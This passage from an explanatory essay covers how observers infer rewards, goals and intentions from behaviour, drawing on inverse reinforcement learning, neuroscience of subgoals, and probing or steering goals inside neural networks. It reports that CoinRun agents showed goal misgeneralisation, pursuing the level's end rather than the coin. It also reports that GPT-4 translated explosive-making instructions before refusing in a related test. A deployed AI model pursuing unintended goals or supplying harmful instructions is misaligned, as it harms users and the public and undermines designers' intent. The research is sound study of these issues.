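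Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *DDCO* (2017) extends the method to continuous movements and chooses the number of options by cross-validation, which checks how well a model fitted to some recordings predicts others. *Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference* (2020) uses approximate inference that also works when the option identifier is a continuous vector. But predicting recordings well doesn't show that the demonstrator has options. According to *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a model without hidden options can also capture actions that depend on one another over time.

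### Which rewards fit the behaviour?

Even an observer who knew which option was running would not know what it was for. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find out by inferring a reward function from behaviour. In an early paper from 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed policy π is optimal, which requires only that

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\le V^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

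A reward of 0 everywhere satisfies this for every policy, because no action is then better than any other. Their algorithm therefore picked a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the programmer, not the agent.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible with unlimited data. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor, and they allow the reward R(s, a, s′) to depend on the state that the agent reaches. Suppose the agent is optimal and sometimes takes each of its best actions. Then a second reward R₂ fits its policy as well as the true reward if and only if there are numbers Ψ(s) such that

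$$\mathbb E\bigl[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\Psi(S')\bigr]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are best under the true reward. Ψ(s) is the value of state s under the new reward. If the trip ends at the door, we can give cells 0 to 5 any values we like and still find a reward that makes going right the only best action in each of them. The behaviour of an optimal robot therefore doesn't even show which of these cells it would rather be in.

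An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\bigl(\beta A_\star(s,a)\bigr)$$

where A⋆ is the advantage of an action under optimal play and β, unlike the termination condition β used elsewhere, measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. Suppose each step costs 1 until the robot reaches the door. With β = 1, the robot goes left 15% of the time in cell 5 and 25% of the time in cell 1, where turning back costs less. These frequencies show how much worse "left" is in each cell, which an optimal robot never reveals.

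Skalse and colleagues prove that, if β is known, such a policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One of them, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state that is 0 where a trip ends. If Φ is the robot's optimal value in each cell, the new reward for going right is 0. The reward for going left is −1.71 in cell 5, −1.54 in cell 4, and closer to 0 in cells nearer the start. Under the original reward the robot seems to want to reach the door quickly, and under the new one it seems to dislike going left, yet both rewards produce exactly the same action probabilities in every cell.

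The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in five when it tries to go right. It might receive −1 for every attempt, or 0 when it moves and −5 when it slips. The average is −1 either way. But if someone dries the floor so that the wheels never slip, the robot receives −1 for going right under the first reward and 0 under the second.

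This ambiguity matters when an inferred reward is used in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, the old data are consistent with any expected rewards in the new one. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the state reached. If the environment stays the same and we only want an optimal policy, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because the rewards still consistent with the data all make the same actions optimal.

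Other kinds of data leave fewer possibilities. One can ask a person to compare two stretches of behaviour, for example, instead of watching what the person does:

| Unlimited data from | What remains undetermined about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Everything except which actions are best |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and moving reward between results |
| Comparisons of all possible stretches, without mistakes | At least the overall scale, and steps that can't happen |
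| The same comparisons, with Boltzmann mistakes | Only steps that can't happen |

The mistakes help again because their frequency depends on how close two stretches are in value, and the result relies on this dependence. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so a method's assumptions seldom hold exactly.

Seeing the agent in more environments also helps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on observers who see an optimal agent in a class of environments that covers all possible transition probabilities. Such observers can infer the reward up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, neither of which changes what the agent prefers.

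### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward is.

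A robot that always goes right might want to reach the door and plan well, it might want nothing and go right regardless, or it might want to avoid the door and always choose the worst way of doing so. Observing it in more environments can't rule out the last explanation, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite of what it otherwise would leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. If the robot wanted to reach the door, a helper that accepted the last explanation would keep it away.

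Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of 0. In any reasonable programming language, the shortest program for this pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program that produces a compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

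They also argue, without proof, that an explanation of human behaviour that people would accept is much longer than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing for the corridor robot, whose designer may have used a short reward and a standard planner. The problem of reversed signs applies to both humans and the robot.

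People nevertheless attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. For example, an observer who assumes that agents usually act to get what they want can reject the interpretation that the robot always defeats its own purpose.

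### Goals of imperfect planners

An observer doesn't have to assume that the agent plans perfectly. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a while, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again from where it ends up. The length of each search is random, and so, to some extent, is its direction. If we leave out errors in observing the states, the probability of a goal g is

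$$P(g\mid\text{moves})\propto P(g)\sum_{p_{1:t}}\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(p_\tau\mid s_\tau,p_{\tau-1},g)\,P(a_\tau\mid s_\tau,p_\tau)$$

where p_τ is the agent's plan at step τ. The plan plays the same role here as the running option in the earlier model. It carries over from one step to the next until it runs out or something unexpected happens, and the observer adds up the probabilities of all the plans that could have produced the moves.

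Suppose the robot is in cell 2, the door is locked and the key is in cell 0. The observer thinks the robot's goal is equally likely to be the charger or the door. A perfect planner heading for the door would go left to get the key, so if the robot goes right, an observer who assumes perfect planning concludes that its goal is the charger. If the robot then rolls past the charger, neither goal can explain its path under that assumption.

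Now suppose that a robot whose goal is the door has a 40% chance of overlooking the key. After one step to the right, the probability that its goal is the door is 0.5 × 0.4/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29. When it rolls past the charger, the probability rises to 1. The observer now knows the robot's goal, and that it will fail unless someone brings it the key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their program on similar problems. In one, an agent used up its only key to get closer to a blue gem, although it needed to collect two more keys first. The program identified the blue gem as the goal even though the agent could no longer reach it. The program keeps a limited number of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict the observed moves. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it. It was highly accurate on many of the problems,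 often with orders of magnitude less computation than an earlier Bayesian method.

The programmer still has to supply a list of possible goals and a planner that tends to move towards them. This excludes an agent that wants to avoid the gem but plans so badly that it approaches it. The method therefore relies on the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, though this assumption is much weaker than assuming perfect planning.

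### Changing the situation

Instead of waiting for the robot to do something informative, the observer can change its surroundings:

- Moving the charger to cell 4 shows where C stops. One version of C stops at the charger wherever it is, and another stops in cell 3 even if there is nothing there.
- Blocking the corridor beyond the charger and opening a side passage to the door shows whether the robot can look for another route. A robot that only has D will keep trying to go right.
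- Making the door worthless shows how the robot stores what it has learned. A robot that calculates values from its option models can change its choice as soon as it learns of the new reward. A robot that stores only the value of each choice has to experience the new reward first.

In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right end. Getting the coin and reaching the end therefore went together during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin, according to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024).

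Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward was correct throughout training, but pursuing either goal earned the same reward in the levels the agent had seen. Agents trained on levels with coins in many different places learned to go to the coin wherever it was.

Moving the coin ruled out one explanation of the original agent's behaviour, but the agent might still have been trying to reach the end of the level, or just to go as far right as possible. Distinguishing between these would require a level that ends on the left.

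### What if the outcome were already secured?

Ward and colleagues turn this kind of test into a definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that it too were guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

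For a policy π, an alternative policy π̂ and a set of outcomes Y, the main condition is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\bigl[U\text{ with }Y\text{ fixed as it would be under }\pi\bigr]$$

where U is the agent's total utility. Suppose again that running D from cell 0 is worth 1.69 and leaving the corridor there is worth 0. If the robot were guaranteed to get the door's value of 12 after six steps even if it left, leaving would be worth 0.531 × 12 = 6.38. This is more than 1.69, so the robot intends to reach the door. Suppose it also rings a bell by rolling through cell 1. Guaranteeing that the bell will ring leaves the value of leaving at 0, so the robot doesn't intend to ring it.

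People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows Y to contain several outcomes, but no smaller set may satisfy the condition. This excludes side effects, such as her receiving the charity's newsletter. Outcomes also count only when the agent's choice makes a difference. A video service doesn't intend to keep a user watching if the user has fallen asleep with the app on, because the video would keep playing whatever the service chose.

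The definition uses the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he thought they were two different people.

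An observer usually can't see the agent's model or its utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Instead of comparing utilities, the observer secures the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. When someone puts the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still runs to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end once it has the coin.

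Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two strong conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it would choose a best policy after every possible change to its environment, and it must depart from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. The earlier robot that wants to avoid the door but always picks the worst policy behaves just like one that wants to reach the door, so by the behavioural test it intends to get there. By the original definition it doesn't, because the alternatives are already better for it even without a guarantee that it reaches the door. The theorem excludes this robot by assuming optimality, which behaviour alone can't establish.

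The tests are also hard to interpret when applied to language models. Ward and colleagues tried them on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When they told it to make the user say "banana", it steered the conversation towards fruit, kept trying if the user said "apple", and stopped once the user said "banana". In another test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

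They suggest two other interpretations of the result. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have recognised them, and the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In both cases the test secured an outcome and also changed what the model knew or how it weighed its goals.

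### Measuring degrees of intention

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of intentional behaviour in Markov decision processes, called agency and the intention quotient. They are meant for analysing past events, for example to determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. The analysis also covers what the system would have done in other versions of the situation.

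A simple measure shows what such numbers can and can't capture. Let P_π be the probability that the agent's policy leads to some outcome, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The difference P_max − P_min shows how much control the agent has over the outcome, and

$$\frac{P_\pi-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

shows how far it uses that control to bring the outcome about. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the robot to the door 90% of the time whatever it does, and the robot can raise this to 100% by driving. It then has little control, so its arrival at the door says little about its aims even if the ratio is 1.

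The ratio doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. In the ordinary corridor, a robot that runs D from cell 0 always reaches the door and always passes the charger on the way. It scores 1 for both, although it would skip the charger if the door were closer. To tell the two apart, we need to know what the robot would do if it could reach the door by another route. The ratio also depends only on the flat policy, so it is the same whether the robot chose D once at the start or chose again at every step.

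### An intention or only more behaviour?

Every test described here produces more behaviour, including Anscombe's question "Why?", since an observer can record the answer. Whether such tests can reach the intention itself depends on what an intention is. If it is nothing more than a pattern in what an agent would do in different circumstances, an observer can learn it directly from the tests, and enough of them would show everything there is to know about it. On this view, Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition describes what an intention is, not just a sign of one.

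This view works well for prediction but less well for explaining what has already happened. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will look for another way to the door can block the corridor and watch. But suppose the robot has D stored as a routine and has a planner that takes over only when a routine fails. On Monday the corridor is clear, and D takes the robot to the door. On Tuesday someone blocks the corridor, and the planner finds the side passage. Tuesday's test shows that the robot can act for the sake of reaching the door. It doesn't show that the robot was acting on a plan to reach the door on Monday, because the planner played no part in that trip.

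If a decision is the inner event that causes an outer action, the observer needs to know what caused the robot's movements on Monday. A test on Tuesday can show this only if the same mechanism was at work on both days. To check that, someone would have to look inside the robot, where there might still be a record of which option was running.

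## What do brains and neural networks show about decisions that behaviour hides?

An engineer can tell which option the corridor robot is running by reading the option's identifier from its memory. Brains have no such labelled memory, and neither do neural networks that learned their behaviour from data. Researchers have to find a signal that varies with the hidden option or goal, then check whether it affects what the person or network does.

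### A subgoal that moves

In 2009, Matthew Botvinick, Yael Niv and Andrew Barto proposed that the brain uses something like options. In *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, Botvinick and Weinstein (2014) explain that option models could help with planning because the planner doesn't have to simulate every step. In one of their simulations, the planner had a 10% chance of losing its place at each step. At that rate, a planner would complete a simulated trip from cell 0 to the door 53% of the time going step by step, and 90% of the time making one jump with D's option model. People have limited working memory, so option models would be useful to them, but that doesn't show that the brain has them.

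The proposal also makes a testable prediction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a prediction error occurs when the prospect of reward turns out better or worse than expected. A learner that trains its own options has a second kind, which concerns the option reward at the subgoal (called pseudo-reward in neuroscience). A change that affects only the subgoal should therefore produce a response in the brain, even if the final reward is as close as before.

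In the corridor, suppose the robot has to pass the charger on its way to the door. It gets a reward of 1 at the door and an option reward of 1 at the charger, and steps cost nothing. As it rolls from cell 0 to cell 1, someone moves the charger from cell 3 to cell 5. The two prediction errors are

$$\delta_{\text{door}}=\gamma\cdot\gamma^{5}-\gamma^{6}=0,\qquad \delta_{\text{charger}}=\gamma\cdot\gamma^{4}-\gamma^{3}\approx-0.14$$

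The door is exactly as far away as the robot expected, but the charger is two cells farther. The robot keeps rolling right either way, so you can't see the error about the charger from its movements. A robot running D has no subgoal at the charger, so it doesn't have this error.

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested the prediction with a video game. Players used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. On some trials, the package jumped before the truck reached it. Critical jumps changed the distance to the package but not the length of the whole route, while control jumps changed neither. If the brain tracked only the length of the whole route, it should respond to both kinds of jump the same way.

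| Method | People | Package became | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (voltage on the scalp) | 9 | Farther | More negative voltage than after control jumps |
| fMRI (blood flow in the brain) | 30 | Farther | Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose with the size of the predicted error |
| fMRI | 14 | Closer | Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, but not the left, rose with the size of the predicted error |

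Earlier studies had linked all three responses to ordinary prediction errors about reward. In the larger fMRI experiment, the effect in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, remained after the researchers controlled for how far the package had moved on the screen.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested whether players found it rewarding to pick up the package, because if they did, a learner without subgoals would also respond to the jumps. The researchers had 22 people choose which of two packages to deliver. The length of the whole route strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect. The jumps might also have simply drawn the players' attention. Brain regions that direct attention did respond to the jumps, but their activity did not follow the change in distance to the package.

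Ribas Fernandes's 2013 thesis, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Behavior and the Brain*, describes a later fMRI study that directly compared errors about reward with errors about the subgoal. The anterior cingulate cortex responded only to errors about reward, perhaps because information about the two levels competes. The thesis also reports that none of its studies found a response to subgoal errors in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. This conflicts with the published result from 14 people. The anterior cingulate cortex responded to the size of an error but not its direction. Such a signal could indicate that something unexpected had happened, but a learner would need other information to know whether to strengthen or weaken a choice.

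Even a reliable subgoal signal wouldn't show whether the brain's response affects how the player drives, because the experimenters moved the package and measured the response but didn't change the response itself. The signal also wouldn't show how many decisions the player had made. Someone who decided once to fetch and deliver the package could register its new distance in the same way as someone who first decided to fetch it and left the delivery for later.

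### Mistakes that come from an old option

Liyu Xia and Anne Collins looked for evidence of options in people's mistakes. They published four experiments in *Temporal and State Abstractions for Efficient Learning, Transfer, and Composition in Humans* (2021), and Xia gives a longer account in *Mathematical Modeling of Human Learning and Decision Making* (2021).

In the first experiment, participants saw two shapes in each trial, one after the other, and had to find which of four keys was right for each. The right key for the second shape depended on the first shape. In one set of rules, the right key was 1 for the circle and, after the circle, 4 for a diamond and 2 for a triangle. Participants practised this set and another in alternating blocks. A final block kept the familiar keys for the first shape but changed those for the second, so the right key for a diamond after the circle was now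 2.

Keys 3 and 4 are both wrong for the diamond, but someone who still uses the old two-step option should press 4, not 3. Early in the final block, 25 participants in the laboratory pressed the key from the old option more often than the other wrong key (p = 0.02). The same happened with 55 people online and in a second experiment with 26 people.

Xia compared these results with simulations of several models. One learned the right key for every pair of shapes but started afresh in each block. Another could reuse one-step rules, but its rule for the second shape didn't depend on the key it had just pressed. This second model did not produce the extra errors, while a model with options did. Xia set the models' parameters by hand to match the overall pattern instead of fitting them to each person's choices.

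A habit of finger movements might also explain some of the errors. In the second experiment, the extra errors after the circle appeared for the diamond but not for the triangle. The option model predicts this, but so does a habit, because the old key for the diamond (4) had often followed key 1 during practice, while the other wrong key (3) never had. For the triangle, both the old key (2) and the other wrong key (4) had often followed key 1. The reaction times are better evidence against a habit. Participants made errors faster when the wrong key fitted a practised sequence, but only late in a block, whereas they made the errors from old options at the start.

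People can also learn a new option without losing a similar old one. *Credit assignment in hierarchical option transfer* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 228 people learned two sets of rules, then a changed version of one of them, and then went back to the originals. At first, they needed 0.30 extra key presses per trial at the second shape under the changed version. When they returned to the old rules, they did as well as before. It made no difference whether the changed version contradicted two or four of the old key assignments. If they had overwritten the old option with the new rules, they should have had to relearn the old ones. The study excluded 31% of the laboratory participants and 49% of those online, mostly students who hadn't learned the original rules well enough, so the result may not hold for slower learners.

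These experiments show that people reuse two-step structure, but they don't show when people choose the second step. A participant might choose both steps when they see the circle, or might wait for the diamond and then remember what usually comes after key 1. Even in Xia's option model, pressing key 1 only makes the old rule for the second shape more likely. The model still selects that rule after the second shape appears.

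### Is there a single decision to find?

Asking when a participant decides assumes that the decision is a single event. Burnston's *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* argues against a common version of this idea. In that version, a reasoning system forms an intention, such as to grasp an ice cream, and passes it to the motor system, which works out the movements.

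Burnston sees two problems with this. First, neuroscientists have found signals related to plans, goals and rules in many parts of the brain and at many times before a movement, so there is no obvious point where control passes from one system to the other. Second, the intention to grasp an ice cream fits many movements, depending on whether the ice cream is in a cone or a bowl, so something else has to determine which movement the person makes.

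In Burnston's alternative account, possible actions compete in the brain's perceptual and motor systems. Thirst increases support for reaching for water, for example, and hunger increases support for reaching for almonds. The decision is the outcome of this competition, reached when support for one action crosses a threshold. Thoughts in words can favour one action, but they don't determine the outcome by themselves.

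When a monkey faces two possible actions, neurons in its premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, signal both before the monkey learns which one is correct. People who must start reaching before they know which target is correct move towards the average position of the targets. This is weaker evidence that the brain prepares more than one action at once, because a single plan to aim between the targets and correct course later would produce the same movement.

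If actions compete in this way, a signal that favours one of them is not yet a decision. Suppose that in cell 0 the support for C is 0.6, the support for D is 0.5, and the threshold is 1. A program that reads these signals would report C, but D could still reach the threshold first. Crossing the threshold could still be a decision in the sense used so far, since it settles what the agent does. Burnston argues against a separate system that produces decisions, which is compatible with the crossing itself being a decision. The argument also leaves room for something like Bratman's commitment, since Burnston cites evidence that people become less sensitive to new information once they cross the threshold.

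Burnston concludes that the word "intention" covers several kinds of mental state. A plan in words, an image of the result and the winning motor programme may all contribute to one movement. Two laboratories that find "the intention" in different parts of the brain may therefore both be right.

### Reading a goal inside a neural network

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial neural network, and they can also change the units and see the effect. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, did both with sequence models, which, like language models, predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. The networks learned to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others were simulated four-legged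 robots. The recordings of the agents' behaviour contained no rewards and did not label which location an agent was heading for.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the grid network. A linear probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict the agent's next subgoal from the network's internal activity at one moment. As the agent's movements gave more evidence of where it was going, the probe assigned more probability to the correct location. The probes worked well from the middle layers of the network to the last.

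A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information. Suppose the corridor robot has a lamp that lights whenever D is running. A probe could read the option perfectly from the lamp, but removing the bulb would not change the robot's movements. To find out whether a variable affects behaviour, researchers have to change the variable and see whether the behaviour changes.

Kobayashi and colleagues did this by adding a controller, a small set of adjustable numbers U, to one layer of the network. If e is the layer's activity, the controller changes it to

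$$e\leftarrow e+Ue$$

They trained one controller for each location and left the rest of the network unchanged. Switching on the controller for blue sent the agent to the blue location. By switching controllers on in sequence, the researchers could make the agent complete tasks that were longer than any in its training and had the locations in new orders. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network and were less effective in the later layers, even though the probes could still read the goal there. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network turns the goal into a particular action over several layers, so the layer where a goal is easiest to read may not be the best one for changing it.

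The controllers show that a small change can make the network carry out a long course of action, but they are weaker evidence about how the network acts without them. The researchers trained the controllers to produce the right behaviour, so the controllers might steer the network in a way that it doesn't normally use. A stricter test would be to change only the activity that the probe reads and check whether the agent turns towards the corresponding location.

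### Finding the switches without labels

To train these controllers, the researchers needed to know where each agent was going. They then built a second network, the metacontroller, which had to find the goals and the times of switching by itself. At each step, it proposes a new code z̃ for a controller and combines it with the previous one:

$$z_t=\beta_t\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)z_{t-1}$$

The number β_t acts as a gate. When it is near 0, the old controller stays in place, and when it is near 1, the new one takes over. The gate therefore works much like an option's termination condition, although it mixes two codes instead of giving a probability of stopping. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including what the agent does later.

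The gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump to nearly 1 when the agent changed its subgoal, although the training objective didn't require it to be fully open or closed. This worked only if the first network had already learned to predict actions and then stayed fixed. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, like a robot that makes one choice for the whole trip. The two training methods therefore divided the same recordings into different options, as one would expect if behaviour doesn't determine the hierarchy. The contrast also suggests that the fixed network's internal activity was already organised around the subgoals.

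The codes also helped with learning. Kobayashi and colleagues gave the agent new tasks that rewarded it once, and only if it visited every location in the right order. An agent that sampled individual actions from the first network's predictions would succeed about once in a million attempts, so standard reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. In their method, internal reinforcement learning, a new policy picks controller codes instead of actions, using only what has happened so far. Over 30 runs, this method typically reached a high success rate, while four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes. One of these picked a new code at every step. It succeeded fairly often at the start but didn't improve, so keeping the same code for many steps was important for learning.

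### Whose goal is it?

The first network learned to predict other agents, so the goal that a probe reads from it is an estimate of where someone else is going. Suppose a network like this learns from robots that roll past the charger 85% of the time and otherwise turn back, and is then used to control a robot. When the robot reaches the charger, nothing inside the network may have settled the next move. The program draws "right" at random, and the network's activity indicates that the robot is going to the door only after that draw. The goal would then be a result of the move it seems to explain, whereas a controller's goal is in place before the first move. The network's goal could still cause the moves that follow.

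*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent trained on rewards to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has no planning procedure written into its program, but the researchers used probes to find internal plans that predict the long-term effects of its actions. Changing these plans also changed the agent's behaviour, which is better evidence that the agent acts on them than the probes alone would provide. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before a move. It forms plans in a way that resembles a search working forwards from the present and backwards from the goal at once.

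Studies of language models have found some similar evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a study that found compelling evidence of planning in models writing rhyming poems. They also cite an earlier finding that a model's internal activity gives some information about the next four tokens, the pieces of text it produces one at a time. This second finding does not show that the model has already chosen those tokens, because activity that reflects the topic of a sentence could also help to predict its next few words.

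### Does a variable that fixes behaviour count as a decision?

A variable can determine what an agent will do without being a decision. If the robot's steering jams so that it can only go right, the robot hasn't decided to go right, but an engineer can still predict its path by detecting the jam and change that path by freeing the steering. The jam therefore passes the tests of reading and intervention.

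Schwarz's control states have to depend on what the agent believes and wants, which rules out the jam. A controller that a researcher switches on by hand doesn't qualify either, because the researcher's aims determine when it is on. In internal reinforcement learning, the agent's own policy, shaped by rewards, picks the controller in response to the situation, which is closer to a control state. But the policy might pick a destination only out of habit. One could check this by making the blue location worthless, as in the earlier test with the door.

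For Hedden, a decision is always a decision to do something, so the variable should represent a course of action and not just a particular series of movements. The codes that the metacontroller learned meet this requirement fairly well. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a code for going to a colour still worked when the layout and switching time changed, even though the agent then had to make different movements.

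The closed gate keeps a controller in place, but on Bratman's account an intention must also resist reconsideration and guide further planning. One could test for resistance by offering the agent a slightly better destination halfway and seeing whether the gate stayed closed. The Sokoban agent's plans may come closer to guiding further choices, since they represent the effects of later moves. But an agent that made a new plan at every step could have such plans without being committed to any of them.

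On Koon's view, an agent's decision-theoretic options consist of consciously controlled movements, so an inner variable that passed all these tests could at most cause the agent to take one of those options. The experiments on networks don't test for conscious control. They also can't show whether an agent compares its movements or the inner states that cause them, because intervening on an inner state changes both.
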